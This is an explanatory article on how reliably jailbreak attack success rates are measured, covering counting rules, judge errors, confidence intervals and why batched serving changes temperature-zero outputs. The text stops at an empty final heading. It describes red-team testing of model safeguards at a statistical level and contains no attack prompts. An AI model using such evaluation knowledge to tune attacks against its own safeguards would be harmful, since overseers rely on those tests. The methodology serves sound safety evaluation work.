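# Confidence intervals and repeated runs for attack success rates when model serving is nondeterministic

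## What an attack success rate measures and what can vary between runs

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed in getting forbidden output from a language model. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a violent crime, and many also put filters around the model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past those safeguards. To test a model or a defense, researchers send it tens or hundreds of jailbreaks and publish the percentage that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people use such percentages to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a fix worked.

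Most papers report a single ASR from one run, meaning one complete pass through all the prompts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object that the ASR is a random variable, so a second run of the same test may well give a different result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that papers in this field rarely report any uncertainty with their results.

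### From one request to a percentage

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains tests for AI systems, shows how such tests usually work. It starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. An attack is a procedure that rewrites a request into an attack prompt, keeping the harmful aim but changing the wording or framing, for instance by turning it into a role-play. The tester sends the attack prompt to the model and any defenses around it, then records the response.

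A judge then labels the response. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. MLCommons uses a group of language models that score each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In most of the hazard categories a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. However elaborate the judge is inside, it ends in a single label, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the ASR is the average of those labels:

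ASR = (responses that the judge labels successful) / (responses that the judge labels at all)

Across eight models whose weights anyone can download, the MLCommons rate came to 18.65%. The same requests without any attack gave 11.08%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use requests instead of responses as the denominator and count a request as a success if any of up to K responses passes the judge. The two definitions agree when each request gets one response, but the rate per request rises quickly with K. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, although the attack has not improved. Monteuuis and colleagues count a prompt only if all k verdicts are harmful, which has probability p^k. With ten attempts,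 a prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of counting as a success under the "any" rule and a 0.1% chance under the "all" rule.

Some published comparisons mix these rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack's score was based on choosing from 392 responses per request, while the older attack's was based on a single response. A confidence interval can't fix this comparison, because the two percentages estimate different quantities.

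### Temperature, seeds and batches

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A high T flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens get a chance, and a low T piles nearly all the probability onto the top token. The software then draws the next token at random. Its random numbers come from a generator whose whole sequence follows from one starting number, the seed. (MLCommons calls its original harmful requests "seed prompts", which is an unrelated use of the word.)

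The formula is undefined at T = 0, so "temperature zero" conventionally means greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant setup in jailbreak research and call it convenient and deterministic, but they would prefer testers to sample responses as real chat services do.

The server's batching can also vary between runs. Graphics processors do more work per second when they handle many requests at once, so a server groups requests into a batch and runs them through the model together. Older servers kept each batch together until its longest response was complete. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) explains that under continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch at every decoding step, so a new request can enter while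 other responses are still being generated, and a finished one leaves immediately. The same paper lists three common serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and Ollama, as using continuous batching by default, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) calls it the standard in all modern serving systems. A prompt in a safety test may therefore share each step with a different set of requests, depending on other users' traffic and the order in which the tester's own prompts arrive.

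### What can differ between two runs

Five things can change when someone repeats a test. One is the model's sampling, which setting the temperature to zero is supposed to make deterministic. Many testers assume that the model will then always give the same response to the same prompt.

| What can differ | For example | Does temperature zero remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of prompts | Another 100 requests from the same hazard categories | No |
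| The attack's own search | Another seed leads the attack to other wordings | No |
| The model's sampling | Other tokens come out of the same probabilities | Yes |
| The server's state | Other requests share the batch | No, though testers often assume that it does |
| The judge | A borderline response gets the other label | Only the random part, and only if the judge too runs at temperature zero |

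The prompts in a test set stand in for all the harmful requests a tester might have written, so a different selection would give a different rate even if the model always gave the same response to each prompt. The selections are small. Beyer and colleagues put the usual test set at 100 to 500 prompts and found papers that cut theirs to 50 or even 40, often with little or no record of how they chose the prompts.

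Many attacks search through random variations of a prompt until one seems to work. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four such attacks with five seeds each. Across seeds, the ASR varied by up to 20 percentage points for most of their configurations, and by 50 in the worst case. It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is because the paper gives the size of its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, a single changed label changes the ASR by 10 points. Testers can keep variation in the search from affecting a comparison by saving the finished attack prompts and sending the same ones again.

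*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often the verdict on a prompt switched between refusal and compliance, called a label flip, when only the model's sampling seed changed. The mean flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature zero. Flips may not change the average success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, the share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. Yet as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

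The server's state is the least visible of the five. According to *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), earlier work on deterministic inference found that outputs can vary even when the prompt, weights and decoding settings are fixed, because the arithmetic still depends on batching and scheduling. Serving noise here means variation of this kind. Monteuuis and colleagues saw similar variation when they sent 20 harmless questions, ten times each at temperature zero, to two of Anthropic's models through a commercial interface. The exact-match rate between responses was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An outsider cannot tell whether batching or something else in the service caused the differences. The test compared wording, and a reworded refusal is still a refusal, so these figures are weak evidence of how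 often a judge's verdict would change.

The judge adds randomness if it is a language model that samples its verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate this with ten responses, of which seven are plainly harmful and three are borderline, so the judge labels them harmful half the time. The same ten responses can have a measured attack success rate anywhere from 70% to 100%. In their experiments, this variation disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero.

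A judge can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tried a translation attack on 50 requests and three models. A keyword check counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), and a language-model judge counted 4 (2.7%). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared several automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

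A judge's error rate measured on one set of responses may not hold on another. Maple and colleagues report that, on human-labeled responses, their judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violations and missed 16.4% of real violations. If those rates had held across the whole benchmark, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but it flagged 18.65% of those under attack. It must have had a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark than on the human-labeled responses, and nobody knows how much lower. Repeating the run would not help, because the judge would make the same kind of errors again.

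### Reading a 95% confidence interval

The usual way to express chance variation is a confidence interval, a range around the measured rate. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 prompts succeed, so the measured ASR is 50%. Its standard deviation is about 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

The "95%" describes the method that produced the range. If the tester repeated the whole measurement many times, with fresh prompts each time, and computed a new interval from each set of results, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate. The tester cannot tell whether any single interval is one of them. Two common mistakes are to read 41.7% to 58.3% as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, and to expect 95% of future runs to fall inside it.

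The uncertainty depends on what "redoing the whole measurement" includes. The calculation for 75 out of 150 treats the prompts as a random draw and the labels as correct. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because sampling during generation and shifts in the kind of prompt add noise. MLCommons faced the same limit, and Maple and colleagues withheld individual models' results in each hazard category, partly because any margin of error they could print would reflect only sampling variation, not the judge's errors.

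### An invented example: 100 prompts against defense A

A small made-up case helps to keep these things apart. A tester has 100 finished attack prompts and sends them to a model behind defense A at temperature zero, one response per prompt, with a judge that always gives the same response the same label. The ASR is the share of the 100 prompts that succeed. Of these prompts,

- 22 succeed in every run,
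- 74 fail in every run,
- 4 succeed in half of all runs, because serving noise tips the response one way or the other.

The expected ASR, meaning the average over a very large number of runs, is (22 + 4 × 0.5) / 100 = 24%. A single run can come out anywhere from 22%, when all four unstable prompts fail, to 26%, when all four succeed. If the four flip independently of one another, the results have these probabilities:

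| ASR in a single run | 22% | 23% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

So the "right" answer of 24% turns up in fewer than half of all runs, and two runs in a row give the same percentage only about 27% of the time. Even then, different prompts may have succeeded in each run. A tester who runs the test once sees one of the five values and no sign that the other four were possible.

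Suppose the run gives 24% and the tester publishes it. Another run on the same prompts could move the figure by two points either way. Another set of 100 prompts might contain 30 that always succeed, or 15, and readers can't tell from the published figure how likely that is. If defense B then scores 20% in a single run of its own, B may be the better defense, or its lower score may come from chance variation in serving or from prompts that were easier to defend against. Readers need to know whether, and by how much, chance alone could change the figure from one run, prompt set or defense to another.

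## Why temperature zero does not give identical outputs on a batched server

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but on a batched server the same prompt can still get slightly different token scores in two runs. Occasionally the difference is large enough to change which token scores highest. The differences come from rounding and from how graphics processors divide long sums among their cores.

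### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers keep most numbers in floating-point form, which has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the position of the point. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100, and so does the next sum.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 0.4 + 0.4 is exactly 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

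The exact sum is 100.8 either way. Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result. Floating-point addition is not.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Much of the software keeps running totals in a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits, which makes the rounding errors smaller, but they still depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which a program added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the program got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms in every layer for every token, and it reproduces its scores exactly only if the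 software groups the terms of each sum the same way every time.

### Why the order changes from run to run

A server that processes exactly the same batch twice normally computes exactly the same scores for the next token. Varying outputs are often attributed to atomic addition, in which a graphics processor's hundred or more cores add their results to a total in the order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models. A model's forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token, normally contains no atomic additions, and library programmers have found ways to combine the cores' results in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result had exactly the same bits.

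On a busy server the batch keeps changing, which can change the result of a request's arithmetic. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request on a processor with two cores. When a request is alone in the batch, the kernel gives half of its sum to each core so that neither is idle, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch holds four requests, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. With three-digit arithmetic and the values 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the request gets 101 when it is alone and 100 when it is batched with three others, whatever those requests contain.

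Thinking Machines Lab concludes that nearly all language-model services give varying outputs at temperature zero mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies. It says servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem. To demonstrate the effect, it multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once by itself and once together with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. A gap that large requires artificial inputs, in this case numbers up to 1,000 whose very large products mostly cancel. The differences inside a real model are slight.

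A kernel without this problem is batch-invariant. Zhao and colleagues write F_n(X)_i for the result that a kernel F computes for request i in a batch X of n requests, and define batch invariance as

x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j, for all n, m, i and j.

The condition requires identical inputs to produce bitwise identical outputs, regardless of the batch size, the input's position in the batch, or the other requests in it. Standard kernels usually meet this condition when the batch sizes are equal (n = m) and break it when they differ.

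### Three operations with long sums

The batch can't affect most operations in a model because they treat each number separately. According to Thinking Machines Lab, three operations need care because they add many numbers together.

RMSNorm rescales the d numbers that represent a token, where d is usually in the thousands, so that their typical size is 1, and then multiplies each by a learned weight w:

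y_k = w_k · x_k / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

The usual kernel computes each token's sum of squares on one core. Batches of 200 and 2,000 tokens therefore use the same order of addition, because extra tokens are processed as cores become free. With only a few tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest fix is never to split the sums. This leaves some cores idle but slows processing only slightly, because small batches finish quickly anyway.

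In matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of K products. Kernels divide the output into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to a core, which computes all of its sums. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large graphics processor busy. The kernel may then divide the K products of each sum among several cores and add up the partial sums, a method known as split-K. Tile size can also change the result. The processor's built-in matrix instructions work on tiles of fixed dimensions, and a tile meant for 256 rows wastes most of its capacity on a batch of 32. Libraries therefore switch to another instruction for small batches, which may add the products in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab avoided these changes in the order of addition by using one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.

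Attention is the hardest of the three. To process a token, the model compares it with a stored "key" for every earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' "values", weighted by how well the keys match. During generation, each request contributes only one new token per step, which leaves many cores idle unless the kernel divides the earlier tokens among them (split-KV). Kernels typically set the number of pieces according to the load and split the tokens evenly, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one load and two pieces of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

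The result of attention also depends on how much of the text the server has already processed. Servers cache keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and some kernels handle cached and fresh keys separately. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 keys in the cache and 48 fresh ones. It needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the fresh ones, five in all. The same 128 keys would fill exactly four blocks if they were all fresh. Writing the fresh keys into the cache before the kernel runs fixes this, because the keys are then always laid out in the same way.

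### What the serving software reads from the batch

Batch-invariant kernels don't settle the matter, because the serving program also decides which kernel to run and with what settings. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, traced several ways in which the current batch affects this decision in vLLM and SGLang:

| Part of the computation | What the decision depends on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
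| Attention | The make-up of the batch | The number of pieces and the size of the tiles |
| Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small networks | The number of tokens in the batch | The kernel settings, which the program looks up in a table by token count |
| All-reduce, which adds up partial results when several processors share a model | The number of bytes that the batch sends | The algorithm, and with it the order of addition |
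| Prefix cache and scheduler | Which openings the server has already stored, and how much work is waiting | Which tokens the server processes together and which one at a time |

The last row matters for jailbreak tests because attack prompts built on a common template often share a long opening. A server processes a prompt's tokens together in a stage called prefill, then generates the response token by token in a stage called decode. When prompts share an opening, the server can keep the keys and values for that opening and reuse them, so the first prompt in a run may go through a different sequence of additions from the rest.

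Nobody can tell from the source code which kernel configurations give the same bits. Xin and colleagues found that two tile widths for attention disagreed on 31 of 32 output probabilities in one setting, while 18 different mixture-of-experts configurations for Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed exactly with the one in SGLang's deterministic mode. They also ran 26 tests that sent one request at temperature zero, usually with different other requests in the batch, in another position in the batch or with more of its prompt in the cache, and compared the exact bits of the probabilities for the first 16 output tokens. Under SGLang's standard settings, the bits changed in 9 tests for Llama-3.1-70B and 5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In vLLM, where not all tests applied, they changed in 19 of 24 tests for Llama and 2 of 23 for Qwen. These counts measure how often the arithmetic depends on the batch, not how often the text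 does, because most of the changes are far too small to affect a word of the response.

In some systems, the content of neighboring requests can affect a request's output, as well as their number. Xin and colleagues note that some servers compress numbers to eight bits using a scale computed from the whole batch, so large values in one request affect how the server rounds the values in the others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point to mixture-of-experts designs that limit how many tokens each small network accepts, so a token's path depends on what else is in the batch.

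### From a rounding difference to a different text

Suppose the two highest scores for the next token differ by Δ, and regrouping the sums changes each score by at most ε. Greedy decoding can switch to the runner-up only if Δ is no larger than 2ε. For most tokens the gap is far bigger than that, so the choice doesn't change. But near ties happen, especially if the software stores the scores in bfloat16. Between 16 and 32, that format can only represent values 0.125 apart, so two close scores can round to the same value, and a tiny change before rounding can move a score by 0.125.

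Once rounding has changed one token, later differences come mostly from the changed text, because the model reads its own output as input. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They ran each request alone through Llama-3.1-8B, then ran them all again at six requests per second, with 512 output tokens each time. In most cases the two responses agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, most pairs matched for few if any tokens before differing again.

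The best-known demonstration comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 distinct responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common response occurred only 78 times, so the 992 must have diverged many more times later. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

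This result comes from one prompt on one model, so it is little evidence of how often outputs would split on other prompts. Both birthplaces are correct, but a split can also change the substance of an answer. Xin and colleagues found that server load alone changed some final answers to grade-school math problems.

Longer responses have more chances to diverge between runs. If each token had a 0.1% chance of switching (an invented figure), the chance of at least one switch in L tokens would be 1 − 0.999^L, which is 2% for a 20-token refusal and 39% for a 500-token response. Real near ties are spread less evenly. For an attack success rate, the near ties that matter most are at the point where the model starts to refuse or comply.

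### Making outputs repeatable, and the cost

Processing each request alone would solve the problem but lose most of the speed gained from batching. Thinking Machines Lab instead replaced the kernels in vLLM with batch-invariant ones and timed 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens from Qwen-3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

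Both vLLM and SGLang now include a mode of this kind, which is off by default. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, lists support for NVIDIA processors of compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 generation onward), AMD's Instinct series and some Intel processors. An older version of the page listed only NVIDIA's newer H-series and B-series, so more testers can use the mode than before. According to Xin and colleagues, both modes run one conservative kernel per operation, compute attention in a single piece, add up results across processors in a fixed order, and use one mixture-of-experts configuration for all batch sizes.

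Gond and colleagues object that this slows down every request when only a few need repeatable output. On their hardware, Thinking Machines Lab's matrix kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. They also ran SGLang with 11 requests at once, and it produced 931 tokens per second in standard mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable response, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

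Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate with the fast kernels and checks the result afterwards:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, which makes the first output token repeatable.
2. It generates the next tokens, typically 32 to 64, in the ordinary way in whatever batch is running.
3. It runs those tokens through the model again in a pass that always has the same size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary. A fixed size means a fixed order of addition, so this pass gives the same result every time.
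4. If the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's own choice at that point and generates the rest again.
5. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the checking pass, so that rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, only slightly below standard mode. A safety evaluation on the tester's own server benefits less, because every request needs the check. Gond and colleagues report that even then, LLM-42 outran SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their eight workloads. Later tests by developers of rival systems gave less favorable results. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request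 needed the check, with 18% of the fast tokens rejected for Qwen3-8B and 45% for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suspect that a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, after which the two computations differ greatly. The software version may explain part of the disagreement. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast as it did in the older version that LLM-42 was built on.

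CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, relies on most fast kernels treating every position in a batch alike when the batch size is fixed. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every decoding batch to 256 positions with dummy tokens. It also turns off split attention during decoding and fixes the order of addition between processors. Across three large models, it produced between 15% and 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when few requests are running. With a single request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode once the padding exceeded 64 positions. The developers tested repeatability by running 32 prompts per model, both alone and in a batch of 32, and found no differences. They generated at most eight tokens per prompt, far fewer than the 102 that matched in the Feynman test, but they also required the probabilities to match exactly,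 which would reveal differences too small to change a word.

Detent builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs still vary because the serving program chooses among them according to the batch. It analyzes the code that makes this choice, finds the smallest set of values to hold constant, and picks the fastest permitted values for the expected traffic before serving begins. For Llama-3.1-70B, it had to fix six values. Xin and colleagues report that Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. The largest gaps come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the slower modes could serve them, so the waiting time kept growing. In two comparisons at loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took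 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent's advantage also depends on tuning it for the right traffic, since it took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for another kind of workload.

This slowdown matters most to a company that serves millions of users. A tester running a few hundred prompts on a private server can usually wait two or three times as long for repeatable results.

### How well the deterministic modes work

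Xin and colleagues found no changed bits when they tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qin and colleagues ran broader tests on two smaller models and found some mismatches. They compared all the next-token scores bit by bit after changing one thing at a time: the batch, the prompt chunk size, whether the server processed a token during prefill or decode, and whether it reused a cached prefix. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched exactly when vLLM and SGLang both used the FlashAttention-3 attention kernel.

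| Model and mode | Batch | Chunk size | Prefill or decode | Stored opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM standard | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM batch-invariant | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SGLang standard | 156/296 | 50/90 | 59/384 | 4/14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SGLang deterministic | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Gemma3-4B, vLLM standard | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
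| Gemma3-4B, vLLM batch-invariant | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma3-4B, SGLang standard | 81/296 | 42/90 | 5/384 | 2/14 |
| Gemma3-4B, SGLang deterministic | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |

On Llama the modes worked perfectly with this kernel, but SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 prefill-or-decode comparisons when it used another attention kernel. On Gemma the modes failed in every column. Some of Gemma's layers look back only over a limited window of text, and FlashAttention-3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it has to enforce that limit. The result also changes the size of its tiles, so one long prompt can alter the arithmetic for every other request. Qin and colleagues stress that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the modes may do all that their developers intended. Most of the time, a mismatch in bits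 also leaves the text unchanged. But testers should not assume that a deterministic mode works for their model. They can check with little effort by sending some of the prompts alone and then in a crowded batch, and comparing the probabilities.

At temperatures above zero, outputs can vary even with a fixed sampling seed. Xin and colleagues tested this in SGLang's deterministic mode. Outputs repeated when every request in the batch used the same kind of sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used greedy decoding or a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. A tester who compares several sampling settings should therefore run each one separately.

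Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, to give a stronger guarantee. Its choice of kernels does not depend on the batch, and a proof checker has verified that scheduling and caching cannot change a request's scores if the compiler and processor behave as assumed. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti runs on only one graphics processor and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode, but it generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

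### What a repeatable result still depends on

A batch-invariant server repeats its output only if everything other than the batch stays the same. Zhao and colleagues state that CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of processors that share the model, and Qin and colleagues describe similar limits for Vosti. With Detent, the output also depends on which values the operator fixed. Xin and colleagues note that two sets of values can produce different texts for the same prompt because they can lead to different orders of addition. All of these orders are legitimate, and none gives the model's "true" output.

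In the invented example of defense A, four of the 100 prompts each succeed in half of all runs. On a batch-invariant server, each of the four would always succeed or always fail, so a tester might measure a 23% success rate every time. Another tester with a different processor or a newer version of vLLM might get 25% every time. Neither result would show that four of the prompts are close to the boundary between success and failure.

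Someone who tests a model through a commercial API has even less control. The user can set the prompt, often the temperature and sometimes a seed, but the provider chooses the hardware, software version, number of processors and kernels, and other customers determine the load. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of hosted models in which the best and worst task scores available from repeated runs differed by up to 70%, at settings that should have given identical output. Those scores are extremes, so two ordinary runs would usually differ by less.

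A provider could let users request repeatable output, and LLM-42 has a per-request switch for this. Without such an option, an outside tester can learn how much the server affects a result only by sending the same prompts several times and counting how often the judge's verdict changes.

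## How often serving noise changes the outcome of a test

Reported rates of changed verdicts at temperature zero range from 0.16% to 12%, partly because researchers counted different things. Serving noise can change the bits of the token scores, the text of the response or the judge's label. The text can't change unless the bits do, and a deterministic judge changes its label only if the text changes. Most changes to the bits or text don't change the label, and only a changed label affects an attack success rate.

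### From changed bits to a changed label

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's choice of token. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, processed fixed sequences of tokens, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The highest-scoring next token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true at only 4.3% of all positions. Running the same sequences alone a second time changed nothing.

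The share of responses that change on a repeat run varies widely between tests. If every token switched independently at a rate of 0.19%, about 61% of 500-token responses would change. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) repeated 700 prompts from attacks on seven jailbreak defenses with greedy decoding, and only 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The typical pair agreed for 448 characters before diverging. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies how models respond to requests in unusual encodings, between 42% and 88% of responses changed on a second greedy run, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped. The flips went in both directions and almost cancelled, so the gap that the paper uses as its result moved by at most 0.010.

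This cancelling is why a flip rate overstates the change in an ASR. Suppose that between two runs on the same n prompts, u labels change from success to failure and v change from failure to success. The flip rate is (u + v)/n, but the ASR moves by only (v − u)/n. The size of a typical move follows from the flip rate. If prompt i succeeds in a share p_i of all runs, and the prompts flip independently of one another, then

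expected flip rate between two runs: f = Σ 2p_i(1 − p_i) / n

variance of the ASR from run to run: Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n² = f / (2n)

The standard deviation of the ASR is therefore √(f/(2n)). In the invented defense A example, four of the 100 prompts each succeed in half of all runs, so f is 2% and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point. With 1,000 prompts and the same flip rate, the standard deviation would be 0.3 points.

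### Kadadekar's tests of batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, by the independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar, examines whether batching changes refusals. It combines four studies, all using greedy decoding, each of which compares the label on the same prompt under two or more serving conditions. The safety prompts are harmful instructions, jailbreak-style prompts and questions that test for social bias. The control prompts are ordinary questions about knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. If batching merely disturbed every output a little, the labels on both kinds of prompt should change about equally often.

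| Study | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: first test | Three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, 31,410 scored responses, batch sizes from 1 to 32 | 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels changed |
| B: more models | 15 models, 127,224 records | Safety flip rates from 0.00% to 2.39%, depending on the model |
| C: batch composition | 14,250 records, five mixes of neighboring requests, batches of 8 | No overall effect that the study could detect; 28 of 31 flips went toward unsafe answers |
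| D: kernels | 55 results from study A that had already flipped | 22 flipped in standard vLLM and none with batch-invariant kernels |

Study A at first seemed to show that batching disturbs safety behavior more than other behavior. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were artifacts of automated scoring, such as when the model refused both times but in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. That is close to the 0.14% for capability labels, so the scorer may have caused most of the initial difference between safety and capability results. Nobody independently checked the 63 cases, so the correction depends on one reader's judgment.

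Requests that arrive together do not necessarily share a batch, so Kadadekar also submitted some prompts explicitly as one batch. This changed 0.80% of the safety labels, and the results agreed with those from the earlier method in 99.4% of cases. The 0.80% comes from the automated scorer, so it too may be several times the real rate.

Study B found no general tendency for safety labels to be less stable than capability labels. Across the 15 models, safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often. The type of safety training showed no detectable link with the flip rate, though a sample of 15 models could reveal only a strong link. Models whose text changed more often under batching had more safety flips (a correlation of 0.909). Some correlation is unavoidable, since a label can flip only when the text changes, but testers can still use it to screen a model by comparing texts before they run a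 judge. The flip rates in study B come from software that looks for text patterns, and Kadadekar did not review the flips by hand. If the same share of them were false as in study A, the highest rate would fall from 2.39% to about 0.6%.

In study C, Kadadekar varied which other requests were in the batch. The minimum detectable effect was 4.7 percentage points, so the study would probably have missed a smaller true difference. That threshold is about 30 times the corrected flip rate from study A, so the study rules out a large effect but provides almost no evidence about one of the expected size. Kadadekar could use the scheduler to confirm batch sharing in only 22.1% of cases. If many of the other requests ran alone, the measured effect would be too small.

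In study C, 28 of the 31 flips (90%) went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 97%. The interval assumes that the 31 flips are independent, but they come from three batch conditions, and there are fewer than 31 independent events if the same few prompts flipped in all three. The paper also describes the scoring in two ways, once as the work of a small language-model judge and once as pattern matching. In study B, 159 flips went toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. In study A, 26 went toward unsafe answers and 18 toward safe ones. The studies show no consistent direction.

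Study D gives the best evidence that the kernels cause the flips. Kadadekar ran the 55 cases on one H100 processor, first with standard vLLM and then with its batch-invariant mode. In standard mode, 25 texts and 22 labels (40%) changed, while no text changed in batch-invariant mode. Kadadekar chose these cases because they had flipped before, so the 40% rate does not apply to ordinary prompts. Even among these cases, 33 did not flip again. The three models were the small ones from study A, and none of the four studies covers very large models, models that run on several processors or temperatures above zero.

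### Why Larsen found a much higher rate

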